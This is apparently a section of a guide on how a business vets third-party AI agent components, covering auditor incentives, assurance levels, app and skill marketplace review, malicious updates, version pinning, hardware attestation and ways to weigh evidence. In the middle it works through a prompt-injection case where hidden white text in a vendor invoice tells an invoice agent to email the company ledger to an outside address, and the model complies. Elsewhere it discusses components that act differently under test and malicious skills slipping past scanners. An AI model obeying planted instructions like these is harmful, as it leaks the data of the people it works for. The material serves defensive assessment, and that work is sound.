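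A summary of the study by Duflo and colleagues reports that auditors under the old system found 7% of factories over the particulate limit, when the true share was 59%. Even if every factory they flagged was over the limit, they passed 52 of every 59 offenders, or 88%. Despite the system's written rules, a compliant factory was therefore at most about 1.1 times as likely to pass as an offender (a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.88).

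Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so their experiment can't show which mattered most. They argue that each one supports the others. Without re-checks, a factory could pay its assigned auditor on the side. With re-checks but no random assignment, an auditor would still win business by being known as lenient. They also found non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in its own right.

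The start-up's auditor has the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors under the old system, and a fee too low to cover the work is a warning sign in both trades, as in the Delve allegations. Re-checking is harder to apply to AI. A second team can measure the same chimney against the same limit, or rerun a fixed set of invoices on the same model weights, but two honest experts may disagree about whether a company takes safety seriously enough. Random assignment needs a large pool of auditors, and Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. The regulator there could also close a factory, while a buyer can only refuse to buy. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors.

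A buyer can still borrow parts of the design. If 20 of the start-up's customers shared the cost of a $30,000 audit, each would pay $1,500, and the auditor would depend on them for its next contract. The start-up would still have to grant access. More cheaply, the invoice company could pick five code changes at random from the audited period and ask the start-up to show it their approval records.

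### Web seals that attracted the wrong sites

Every eligible factory in Gujarat had to submit an audit, but where certification is voluntary, its value also depends on who applies. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, examined about half a million popular websites and compared those that displayed a seal from one of two certifiers, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, with those that did not. He used automated tests by the company SiteAdvisor to identify sites that sent spam, offered spyware or otherwise put visitors at risk. The likelihood ratios below are calculated from his counts.

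| Seal | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy, with the seal | Untrustworthy, without it | Likelihood ratio of the seal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 5.4% | 2.5% | 0.45 |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 2.4 |

A ratio below 1 means the TRUSTe seal was evidence against a site. Lax certification alone could not cause this, because the ratio would have been 1 if TRUSTe had passed every applicant and good and bad sites had applied at the same rate. Untrustworthy sites must have applied at a higher rate, and TRUSTe did not reject enough of them to offset this. Edelman reports that TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments and had revoked only two certificates in ten years. The sites it certified also paid its fees.

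BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail, but the evidence that this worked is weak. Only three of its sites were untrustworthy, and the difference from other sites was not statistically significant. Among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, Edelman's estimate for BBBOnLine was negative but also not statistically significant. BBBOnLine also had a backlog of applicants and later stopped accepting new ones for its privacy seal.

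TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study's conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something before it was certified. Neither figure rules out Edelman's result, because a certifier can reject 12% of applicants and still pass many bad ones. A stronger objection is that SiteAdvisor's tests covered spam and spyware, which TRUSTe's privacy rules mostly did not restrict. Edelman discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

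The same problem could affect an optional badge for AI skills, because publishers of the least trustworthy skills may have the most to gain from one. It is probably milder for SOC 2, because good and bad suppliers alike need a report to win large customers.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues designed their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The costs are their own estimates, which they call very uncertain.

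| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Private tests, limited attacks on the system, interviews with key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some of the internals of key systems, samples of training logs, decision records, staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests, extensive attacks, checking that the tested model is the one in use | $1 million or more |
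| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, and any process or decision | Continuous monitoring, accounting for computing power, reviewing major decisions as the company makes them | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Several separate audit teams, hardware checks, rewards for whistleblowers | Several million dollars a year |

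The levels also differ in what an auditor can hope to find.

| Level | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Negligence; a selective choice of favourable results; broken policies in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed systems; sophisticated fraud |
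| AAL-3 | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring or involves several parties |
| AAL-4 | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The two lower levels are weak against fraud because the auditor still has to trust the company to some degree. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without verifying them. At AAL-2, the auditor gathers direct evidence but assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving the audit team. A company can therefore hide a risky system by leaving it off the list, just as the start-up could hide emergency changes from its SOC 2 auditor.

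Brundage and colleagues say that fees should never depend on the result, but they require the money to come from somebody other than the audited company only from AAL-3 upwards. Auditors at the two lower levels, who are least able to detect fraud, may therefore also have a financial reason not to look for it. Alternative sources of payment include insurers, regulators' funds, industry levies and business customers. Insurers are promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues recommend none of these yet, because there is little evidence on how well they work, but call for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

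### How far practice had reached by December 2026

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 immediately achievable and cited an outside review of an Anthropic risk report as one of its first examples. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by early to mid-2026, given investment in protecting trade secrets and in standard methods. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

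In December, the six companies that had signed a White House accord on AI (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for finishing the audits. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum internal standards for safety controls, so some auditors may start work before they have those standards to check against.

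These pledges don't show whether the timetable was right, because the timetable concerned what auditors could do, not what companies would agree to. They suggest that outside audits were not yet routine. A company could probably keep its promise with an AAL-1 audit or something weaker. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs an audit firm that would gain from stricter requirements, but readers can confirm the omission in the accord's text.

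### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a whole company because an accurate finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. They call this an abstraction error and describe four kinds, which could all occur at the start-up:

- *Portfolio blindness* means auditing the most visible system and missing a riskier one. The start-up's auditor might examine the main server and never learn of a test server that holds copies of the same ledgers.
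- *Configuration drift* would occur if, after the audit, the start-up added a tool that can edit the ledger.
- *Non-compositional safety* means that parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together.
- *Boundary mismatch* means that one entrance is well guarded and another is not. The server might check credentials on every request while its backups sit in storage that a former employee can still open.

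Unsafe combinations matter most to a company that assembles an agent from other people's components. Suppose the invoice company connects an email tool so that the agent can ask vendors about missing totals. The skill's script accurately extracts all the text from each PDF, including white text. The server returns ledger records only to the company, and the email tool sends only the messages the agent writes. The model almost never enters a wrong account. Then a vendor sends an invoice with a hidden instruction to email a copy of the ledger to an outside address, and the model follows it.

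The company's three claims are still true. The script sent nothing out, the server answered the right customer, and the claim about the model covered wrong payments when only the payment-entry tool was connected. No audit of a single supplier would have found the problem, because it appeared only when the company combined the parts. Combining parts can also reduce risk. A model that is easily misled can be fairly safe if the payment tool refuses any account outside the vendor register.

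The invoice company has less reason than a regulator or an insurer to rely on an audit of the supplier's organisation, because it has to decide whether to connect release 3.2 of one server to one agent. A careful organisation can ship a bad release, and its auditor will not have seen the buyer's email tool. Brundage and colleagues argue that the company is the best unit for judging a developer's overall risk, which is sensible for a regulator or an insurer. They also recommend combining audits of developers with assessments of how customers use their systems.

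An audit of the publisher's organisation is more useful for some components than for others. The invoice skill is a fixed set of files, so once an engineer has read them, knowing how the publisher is managed adds little. The start-up can change its server at any time, and only its own staff and procedures prevent a bad change. An audit of the start-up is therefore useful evidence about the server, as long as the company also tests the release and then the assembled agent. The open-weight model falls in between. The company can test the weights itself, but only somebody with access to the publisher's training records could check whether anyone tampered with the training data. Brundage and colleagues wrote their framework for models with unpublished weights and say that only part of it applies to open ones.

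### Cost, secrecy, scarce auditors and box-ticking

Such audits cost too much for most components. If the start-up charges each customer $12,000 a year, even the cheapest AAL-1 audit would cost as much as 25 customers pay in a year. Brundage and colleagues reply that automation and shared infrastructure may lower prices, and that less risky systems need less assurance. Desai also wants requirements that match the risk. Brundage and colleagues concede that audit requirements might lead small start-ups to abandon products. Their reply is more convincing for a widely used model, because a $1 million audit that serves 10,000 business customers costs $100 per customer, far less than any of them would spend on a comparable examination.

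Suppliers also object that deep access could expose trade secrets or help thieves steal a model. Other industries handle this by having auditors work on site, on monitored devices, or in small teams that may not share details with colleagues. Technical protection is less mature: Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a method that keeps both the model and the auditor's tests private, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Secrecy can justify restricting how an auditor sees something. But if the supplier refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion, and a buyer can do the same.

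The shortage of auditors is harder to solve. Brundage and colleagues estimated at the end of 2025 that specialised bodies employed only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI safety. They propose training academics, accrediting auditors and letting specialist firms work under a lead auditor. A small field also makes independence difficult. Many experts own shares in the companies they would audit, so Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly and require everyone else to disclose theirs. Other professions often treat an auditor's independence as threatened when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor that worked only for the six companies in the White House accord, and earned equal fees from them, would get about 17% of its fees from each.

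New auditors may also struggle to keep up. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues propose fixing the goals of an audit and letting the methods change, so that an auditor can replace an outdated test without waiting years for a new standard. However, this also lets a supplier look for an auditor whose methods suit it.

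The most serious objection is that audits may become box-ticking, and a shallow audit can be worse than none if buyers relax their own checks. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own tests and keep them private, which also makes it harder for a supplier to rehearse. They also want an oversight body that can have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. The Gujarat experiment gives some support to repeat audits. Auditors there already worked under certification, rotation and the threat of losing their licences, but they reported far more truthfully once the system included re-checks.

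## Relying on marketplace review and keeping an approval valid after updates

Nobody is likely to pay an auditor to examine a free invoice skill, so for most small components the only outside check is the marketplace's own review, done before or soon after listing. App stores have far more experience with such reviews than skill marketplaces do.

### How Apple and Google review apps

Apple's *About App Store security* describes several layers of review. Developers identify themselves and agree to Apple's rules. Software scans every app and update for known malware. Human reviewers check that the description and screenshots are accurate and that the app doesn't request sensitive data it doesn't need. After release, users can report problems, and Apple removes apps that prove harmful. Google Play has a similar process, in which Google verifies developers, runs more than 10,000 safety checks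 on each app, combines human reviewers with AI models, and checks apps again after publication.

Apple's operating system also protects users from apps that get past its reviewers. Apple's *App security overview* describes how the system controls apps' access to user data, so such an app still needs the user's permission to open the photo library. Apple admits that these protections can't stop users from being tricked into granting access. Many skills have no such limits, because they run with all the permissions of the agent that loads them. A skill marketplace with reviewers as good as Apple's would therefore still protect its users less.

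### What rejection counts leave out

Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* states that Apple reviewed 9,100,620 submissions in 2025 and rejected 2,093,244 (23%). Apple later approved about 387,000 submissions it had first rejected. It also removed 166,899 apps from the store, about 90,600 of them for fraud and 72,300 because they were outdated. Google reports that it blocked more than 1.75 million apps in 2025 and banned over 80,000 developer accounts, but it doesn't give the total number of submissions.

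Most of Apple's rejections have little to do with malice. Reviewers cited the performance rules about 1.35 million times and the safety rules about 151,000 times. The performance rules cover problems such as crashes and unfinished features.

These figures also don't show how many malicious apps reviewers missed. Two stores could each report rejecting 1,000 malicious apps when one had received 1,010 and the other 2,000. The first would have missed about 1% of the malicious apps it received, and the second would have missed half.

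Most of what is known about harmful apps that marketplace review misses comes from outsiders. *Hundreds of Malware-Laden Apps Downloaded 42 Million Times From Google Play*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that the security company Zscaler found 239 malicious apps on Google Play between June 2024 and May 2025. Gangwar's *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (November 2026) describes a network of more than 400 apps and websites, with apps on both Google Play and the App Store, that looked like innocent tools and revealed a deepfake generator after installation.

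A spyware app called MySupport stayed on Apple's App Store from April to the end of September 2026. Apple removed it after a report from Amnesty International, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *For months, malware stayed on Apple’s App Store*. Tsai (2026), in *UltraMob Government Malware in the App Store*, quotes the writer Nick Heer, who points out that outsiders don't know how unusual this case is. Tsai suspects there are many more such apps, since the people who find them have probably examined only a small part of the store.

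A marketplace could measure how often its review misses harmful components by planting some and counting how many get through. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, did this on a small scale at the firm Workloft, where their check blocked nine of the ten bad skills they planted. With so small a sample, the true block rate could be as low as 61% at the usual 95% confidence level, and it could be lower still for skills written to evade the check. A buyer can ask a marketplace whether it runs such tests and what the results were.

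### Approved first, harmful later

Even a perfect review covers only the version the reviewers saw. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that the company removed nearly 59,000 apps in 2025 because their developers had changed them after approval in order to commit fraud.

Browser extensions have the same weakness, because browsers normally install updates without asking. In December 2024 an attacker tricked an employee of Cyberhaven, a data security company, into granting access to the company's Chrome Web Store account. The attacker uploaded an altered version of Cyberhaven's extension that could steal login data, and the store approved it. Cyberhaven said the altered version was live for about 25 hours. The extension had roughly 400,000 users, though only browsers that updated during those hours received the malicious code.

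The developer of The Great Suspender, an extension that saved memory by pausing unused tabs, sold it in June 2020. The new owner didn't have to break into an account to change the extension, and later added code without telling users. Google disabled the extension as malware in February 2021, when it had about 2 million users.

Few people examine updates before installing them. Apple counted an average of 46.6 billion automatic app updates a week in 2025, against 0.7 billion manual ones. Malicious updates can also reach users through AI skills. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August 2026 that attackers had copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these copies had 1.7 million downloads, although download counts can be faked.

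### ClawHub before and after scanning

ClawHub began with very little review. On 1 February 2026 the security company Koi (2026) published an audit of all 2,857 skills then listed. Koi found 341 malicious ones, or 12%, and traced 335 of them to what appeared to be a single campaign. By 16 February the marketplace had more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones.

The marketplace responded by sending every skill to VirusTotal. OpenClaw said that a language model would analyse the whole package, and that ClawHub would approve skills judged benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and block downloads of malicious ones. ClawHub would also rescan every active skill daily. Repeat scans can be useful even if the files haven't changed, because an updated scanner may detect a threat it missed before. OpenClaw called the system "not a silver bullet" and warned that it could miss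 harmful instructions written in ordinary language.

Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the marketplace from February to May and found five malicious skills that users could still download. At least one had a "pass" on its page. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such skills, so it gains from alarming findings, but OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts, so it evidently accepted these findings. This is only one team's count, and nobody knows how many other malicious skills there were.

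One of the five gave financial advice and fetched its list of recommended products from the publisher's website every time it ran. The publisher could change the advice after installation without altering any file in the skill. Neither a daily scan of the files nor a recorded hash would have detected such a change.

In June the marketplace began checking skills before publication instead of afterwards. According to OpenClaw, a language model uses the results of three scanners and the skill's origin and history to label it clean, suspicious or malicious. Of 67,453 skills, it labelled 206 malicious (0.3%) and 25,504 suspicious (38%). The 0.3% can't be compared directly with Koi's 12%, because the marketplace had been removing malicious skills for months and made these judgements itself. The "suspicious" label, like Hugging Face's "caution" label, is too common to be much use to a buyer.

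### Who published it, and what it does

Marketplaces can check who published a component (an identity check) or what it does (a behaviour check). A buyer who sees "verified" on a listing needs to know which check the word refers to. The table covers three skill marketplaces and three larger directories. Two of the skill marketplaces are described as Holzbauer and colleagues found them in March 2026. The entries for the official MCP registry and OpenAI's app directory describe their rules when they opened to developers, in September and December 2025 respectively.

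| Directory | Check of identity | Check of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub, since June 2026 | GitHub login; ClawHub confirms the publisher and origin | Three scanners and a language model, before publication |
| Skills.sh | None; the site lists skills that people install with its tool | Several outside scanners |
| SkillsDirectory | GitHub login | More than 50 fixed rules |
| Official MCP registry | Control of the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name | Left to package hosts and other directories |
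| OpenAI's app directory | Verified person or organisation | Review of the app and its tools before listing |
| Microsoft 365 apps | Verified publisher | Store validation; optional self-attestation and certification |

Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) reports that Anthropic opened its marketplace of skills and plugins to companies on its Team plan in February 2026. In August, Anthropic began scanning these add-ons for malicious code, but only for customers on the Enterprise plan, which requires at least 20 seats. Novaknown openly criticizes this policy. If its account is right, two companies could install the same skill from the same marketplace, but only the one on the Enterprise plan would have a malware scan as evidence that the skill is safe.

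The start-up could list its server in the MCP registry under its own web domain. The company would then know that the entry came from somebody who controlled that domain, but not whether the server checks who is asking for a ledger. Identity checks can still deter fraud by making it harder for a banned publisher to open another account. They deter less if anyone can register a convincing name, a problem Underhill (2026) reported in June in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*. They don't help when an attacker takes over a real publisher's account, as happened to Cyberhaven.

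A listing can also point to files that its original publisher no longer controls. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory mostly link to repositories on GitHub, a site where developers store code. If the owner of a repository abandons or renames the account, a stranger may be able to claim the old name and put different files at the same address. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills, 77 on Skills.sh and 44 on SkillsDirectory, that pointed to seven repositories open to this kind of takeover.

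Most of these skills had few users. Those on Skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads, though one had 2,032. The researchers registered the account names themselves to prevent misuse. Because they had to create each account by hand, they tested only repositories with at least five GitHub stars, so the true number is probably higher. ClawHub is less exposed because it stores the files itself. Holzbauer and colleagues recommend that other marketplaces do the same and keep snapshots that nobody can alter.

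### Keeping the approval of the invoice skill valid

The invoice company can follow that advice without waiting for a marketplace. After approving version 1.4, it saves the folder in its own storage, records the hash and turns off automatic updates. Its agent then loads a skill only if the skill's hash is on a list of approved hashes. A stranger who takes over the publisher's repository can't change the saved copy.

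The hash has to cover everything that affects what the skill does. Here it covers nearly everything, because the company requires the script to make no network connections, so the publisher can't supply new content later. The main exception is the library that reads PDF files, whose version the company should also pin.

When the publisher releases version 1.5, the engineer should compare its script and instructions with the approved version line by line. For a forty-line script, this may take minutes. The engineer should check the publisher's summary of changes against the files rather than rely on it. A series of small changes can add up to something that nobody would have approved at once, so it makes sense to reread the whole skill every few versions.

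The company should also decide in advance which changes void an approval. Several of them leave the skill's files untouched.

| Change | What to repeat before using the skill again |
|---|---|
| Any file in the skill's folder | Review of the differences; sandbox runs if they affect instructions, files, commands or addresses |
| The PDF library | Sandbox runs, including malformed PDF files |
| The agent's model or standing instructions | Sandbox runs with the new model or instructions |
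| A new tool, such as email | Tests of the whole agent |
| A new owner of the publisher's account | A full reading of the next version |
| A newly reported flaw in the approved version | Everything that the flaw affects, with the skill switched off meanwhile |

A company that stays on a fixed version also keeps that version's flaws. Waiting a week before accepting updates would have avoided the altered Cyberhaven extension, which was available for only about a day, but not The Great Suspender, which stayed available for months. The wait also leaves known flaws open for another week. A reasonable compromise is to delay ordinary updates and review security fixes on the day they appear.

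An expiry date limits how long a company relies on an approval that an unnoticed change has voided. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that something voids an approval without the company finding out. After three months, about 6% of approvals would no longer be valid (1 − 0.98³), and after a year about 22% (1 − 0.98¹²). The real rate is unknown and varies between components. Approvals might reasonably last a year for a fixed set of files and three months for a server that its supplier can change.

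Finally, the company needs a way to withdraw an approval quickly. It can't leave this to the marketplace, because blocking new downloads doesn't delete the copies that people already have. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a campaign in which researchers still counted 487 public repositories with the malicious files on 26 November, even though the original account had disappeared. One of the skills was still on Skills.sh with three security audits marked as passed.

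If every agent checks a list of approved hashes before loading a skill, the company can withdraw the invoice skill by deleting one line from the list. It should also record which machines have the skill and which passwords and keys the skill could have accessed, since these may need replacing. A short rehearsal of the withdrawal would show whether the skill stops working everywhere.

### Why a hosted server needs something else

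None of this locks the start-up's MCP server to one version, because the company has no files to hash or compare. The company can record a hash of the tool names and descriptions that its production account receives and have the agent stop if they change. Similarly, when OpenAI's directory opened, developers had to resubmit an approved app to change a tool's name, inputs or description. Neither measure detects a change in the code behind an unchanged description.

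Two technical measures could narrow this gap. The first is a signed build record. The service that builds the program from source code signs a statement identifying the source, the build steps and the hash of the result. If a laboratory has read the source code for release 3.2, this record links its findings to one particular program, but it doesn't show that the start-up's server is running that program.

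Hardware attestation can connect the build record to the software that is actually running. Some processors can run software in a protected area, compute a hash of what they have loaded and sign it with a key that the chip's maker vouches for. The company's agent could request this signed hash whenever it connects, compare it with the one in the build record and refuse to send anything if they differ. An update would then interrupt the service until somebody reviewed it. Apple's Private Cloud Compute service, announced in 2024, uses this principle. Apple publishes the software images, and its devices send requests only to servers that can prove they are running one of them. A host that rents out open-weight models could use the same method to show that it hasn't substituted a cheaper one.

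For the ledger claim, attestation would have to meet several conditions:

- Somebody the company trusts has read the source code, because a faulty program can have a perfectly valid hash.
- The signed hash also covers the settings that decide who may read a record, or a change of settings could remove the check and leave the hash the same.
- The encrypted connection ends inside the protected area. If another machine decrypts the traffic first, that machine can read the ledger data.
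- The people who run the hardware can't tamper with it. In October 2025 researchers with physical access to servers extracted secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors, including keys used for attestation.

The last condition is easier to meet if the start-up rents its machines from a large cloud provider, because its own staff then can't touch the hardware. A small start-up may still be unwilling to rebuild its service around attestation for one customer that pays $12,000 a year. In that case, the company has to rely on the 14 days' notice in the contract, repeat its test with two trial accounts every week, and set the approval to expire after three months. It should also give the server credentials that open only the records the agent needs and that the company can cancel without the start-up's help.

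## Setting the evidence required and reaching a decision

The invoice company can't run every kind of check on every component. A skill that formats meeting notes needs less examination than one that reads bank details. Several established schemes match the evidence they require to the risk, and a buyer can borrow from them.

### How existing schemes match evidence to risk

Google requires a yearly security assessment of apps that request its most sensitive permissions, such as reading a user's email. According to Google's *Security Assessment*, an app needs assurance level AL1 or AL2, depending on its number of users, the permissions it requests and other signals. The level can rise as the app grows, and an app that has passed at AL2 must keep passing at AL2.

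Both levels have the same requirements and differ only in the method of assessment, according to *Assurance Levels* by the App Defense Alliance, the industry body behind the framework. For AL2, an authorised laboratory tests the app, the systems that run it and the places where it stores user data. Google sets the level, so a developer can't choose the easier assessment. The scheme contains little about agents so far. The Linux Foundation's *App Defense Alliance Launches Certified Products Portal* (2026) reported in May that an assessment for AI applications was still under development.

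Microsoft 365 has three classes of evidence, which Mawani (2025), in *Microsoft 365 Certification*, describes as administrators see them beside an app or agent:

- *Publisher Verified* means that Microsoft has confirmed which organisation published the app. Microsoft's *Publisher verification* warns that the badge does not indicate quality.
- *Publisher Attested* means that the supplier has answered questions on more than 80 factors, usually in an hour or less. Microsoft checks the answers for consistency but does not verify them independently.
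- *Microsoft 365 Certified* means that an outside assessor has reviewed the supplier's evidence. Apps that connect to services outside Microsoft also need a yearly penetration test, and an app fails automatically if it has permissions it doesn't need. Microsoft recommends this class for apps that need close governance or that use Graph, its interface to customers' data.

Even the highest class leaves gaps. When a system has more than 30 servers or other parts, Microsoft normally requires the assessor to sample only four. If 10% of the parts in a large system were faulty, a random sample of four would miss them all about 66% of the time. An app can also pass without meeting every control, and the pass marks are secret. The evidence behind the badge is more informative than the badge itself, and customers' administrators can read it unless the supplier opts out.

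Microsoft appoints the assessor, which prevents suppliers from looking for a lenient one. The supplier still pays for the work, which takes 6.5 days according to Claranet's *Microsoft 365 App Compliance Certification*. Claranet, the appointed assessor, also sells advice on making an app compliant, so it may judge a design it suggested.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* (2025) sets out four levels of label for smart home devices. Level 1 covers three basics, such as having no universal default password, and Level 2 covers every mandatory requirement of a European standard. Both rely on the manufacturer's declaration. At Level 3 a laboratory also scans the device's software, and at Level 4 it tries to break into the device. The agency's own fees rise from S$57 to S$2,347, according to its *CLS(IoT) Updates* (2025). Since April 2025 an approved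 laboratory has had to review the declarations for Levels 1 and 2, but it does not have to test the device.

A higher level therefore doesn't always mean a stronger kind of evidence. In March, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers (Factsheet)* (2026) announced that Singapore plans to raise the compulsory level for home routers from 1 to 2 by 2027. Manufacturers will have to meet more requirements but will still show compliance by declaration. Google's scheme instead keeps the requirements fixed and changes how a laboratory checks them.

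The Singapore scheme also seems designed for honest manufacturers. The agency tells them to scan their software and remove any malware before they submit it for Level 3. This helps a manufacturer that has picked up malware by accident, but a dishonest one could use the same scans to test whether its malware would get past the laboratory's scanners.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, divides most hardware and software sold in the EU by type. Manufacturers of ordinary products may assess their own compliance. Products listed as "important" fall into two classes. For the lower class, which includes password managers, manufacturers may assess themselves only if they fully follow recognised standards or certification schemes. For the higher class, which includes firewalls, they need an outside assessment. The EU can also require certification for a few critical products, such as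 smart cards. Under the adopted timetable, most of the Act's requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

Open-source products on the "important" list can avoid outside assessment if their makers publish the technical documentation. Software that nobody supplies commercially falls outside the Act, so the free invoice skill might face no requirements.

None of these schemes knows what a particular buyer will do with a component. A skill with ten users looks unimportant by Google's measure, even if one of the ten is a bank. The invoice company should therefore write its own rule, based on what the component can reach:

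| What the component can reach | Minimum evidence before use |
|---|---|
| Public or invented data only | An identified version and the supplier's statement |
| Company data, with no way to send it out or change records | The above, plus a scan and a sandbox run or behavioural test |
| Company data, with a way to send it out or change records | The above, plus a review by somebody the company chose |
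| Payments or access rights, without a person's approval | The above, plus independent tests of the exact version in the assembled agent |

The company can't scan a hosted server or run it in a sandbox, so tests from trial accounts and a signed warranty have to make up for some of the missing evidence. The company should decide for itself which row applies to a component, as Google does, because every supplier has a reason to describe its component as low-risk.

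### How each tier stands up to each kind of gaming

The kind of evidence matters as much as the amount when a supplier may be dishonest. The table rates each tier of evidence assuming the supplier knows how the assessment works.

| Route | Self-attestation | Static analysis | Sandbox and behavioural testing | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | Weak: the buyer sees only the statement, though a penalty deters some suppliers | Strong for a short script, which can contradict the supplier; weaker for instructions and weights | Fairly strong: a log shows what the component did, but not what a remote server did with the data | Medium: the auditor checks records, but the supplier can forge or omit some |
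| Narrow scope | Weak: the supplier chooses the wording, unless the buyer writes it | Strong if the buyer has every file; no help with a hosted server's code | Medium: the result covers only the inputs and conditions tried | Weak: the supplier usually sets the scope |
| Lenient assessor | None: the supplier assesses itself | Strong if the buyer does the work; weak if the supplier picks which scan to show | Strong if the buyer does the work; weak if the supplier picks which test to show | Weak if the supplier chooses and pays; better if somebody else assigns the auditor |
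| Different behaviour under test | None: nobody runs the component | Fairly strong for code, because a trigger has to be in the files; weak for model weights | Weak: the component can recognise the test or wait for it to end | Medium: staff can prepare for a planned visit, but surprise checks help |
| Change after approval | Weak: the statement can stay the same while the component changes | Strong if the buyer records a hash; the result doesn't cover later versions | Strong for files with a recorded hash; weak for a hosted server | Medium: the auditor can test how the supplier controls changes, but only over a past period |

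Every tier of evidence has at least one weak entry, so a buyer who suspects dishonesty needs evidence from more than one tier, for example by both reading a skill and running it.

### A trust score and what it can hide

It is tempting to merge all the evidence into a single grade. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, proposes four levels for skills: unsigned (L0), signed (L1), community verified (L2) and formally verified (L3). The level depends on a score built from four signals, each between 0 and 1:

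score = 0.3P + 0.3B + 0.2C + 0.2H

P is provenance, meaning who published and signed the skill. B is behaviour, as judged by static analysis. C reflects community use and reviews, and H reflects the skill's history of security problems. L1 starts at a score of 0.25, L2 at 0.50 and L3 at 0.75. If the skill depends on other skills, its score is multiplied by the lowest score among them.

Adding the signals lets good evidence of one kind hide a failure of another. If static analysis finds a critical violation, B is 0, but a skill with perfect scores on the other three signals still scores 0.7 and counts as "community verified". A new, unsigned skill from an anonymous author can also reach that level, even though nobody in the community has used it. It scores exactly 0.5 if the analysis finds nothing and an empty history counts as clean. A buyer can avoid both results by setting a minimum for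 each kind of evidence, so that a critical finding blocks a skill regardless of its total score.

Bhardwaj proves that positive evidence never lowers the score. This property rewards honest suppliers for improving their skills, but it also means faked downloads can't lower the score. The score halves about every 69 days without an update. An update restarts this decay and prompts a new evaluation, but a supplier can also use an update to add malicious code after approval.

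The name of the top level implies a stronger guarantee than the method can give. Bhardwaj's proof covers only the operations that his tool extracts from a skill's code and configuration, not commands that a script assembles while running or the effect of written instructions on a model. A skill can also reach L3 without a clean analysis, since one with a B of 0.2 scores 0.76 if its other signals are perfect.

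### Combining the evidence on the invoice skill

Instead of adding points, the company can estimate how much each result changes the chance that the publisher wrote the skill to do harm. All the figures below are assumptions.

| Check | Malicious skills that pass | Harmless skills that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Scan, if the publisher has not practised on it | 20% | 85% |
| Sandbox run, if the publisher has not prepared for it | 13% | 98% |
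| Scan, with an adaptive supplier | 90% | 85% |
| Sandbox run, with an adaptive supplier | 70% | 98% |
| Review by an engineer the company chose | 10% | 95% |

The company also assumes that 1% of comparable skills are malicious, which is between the 0.3% that ClawHub's own system labelled malicious in June 2026 and the 12% that Koi found there in February. The first sandbox rates are close to those Ji and colleagues measured. The rates for an adaptive supplier and for the engineer are guesses.

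Each pass multiplies the odds of malice by the malicious pass rate divided by the harmless one. If the publisher has not practised, the odds after both automated checks are

(1 ÷ 99) × (0.20 ÷ 0.85) × (0.13 ÷ 0.98) ≈ 0.0003

or a chance of about 0.03%. The same calculation is easier to follow as a count of 100,000 skills:

| | Malicious | Harmless | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
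| Pass the scan and sandbox, no practice | 26 | 82,467 | 0.03% |
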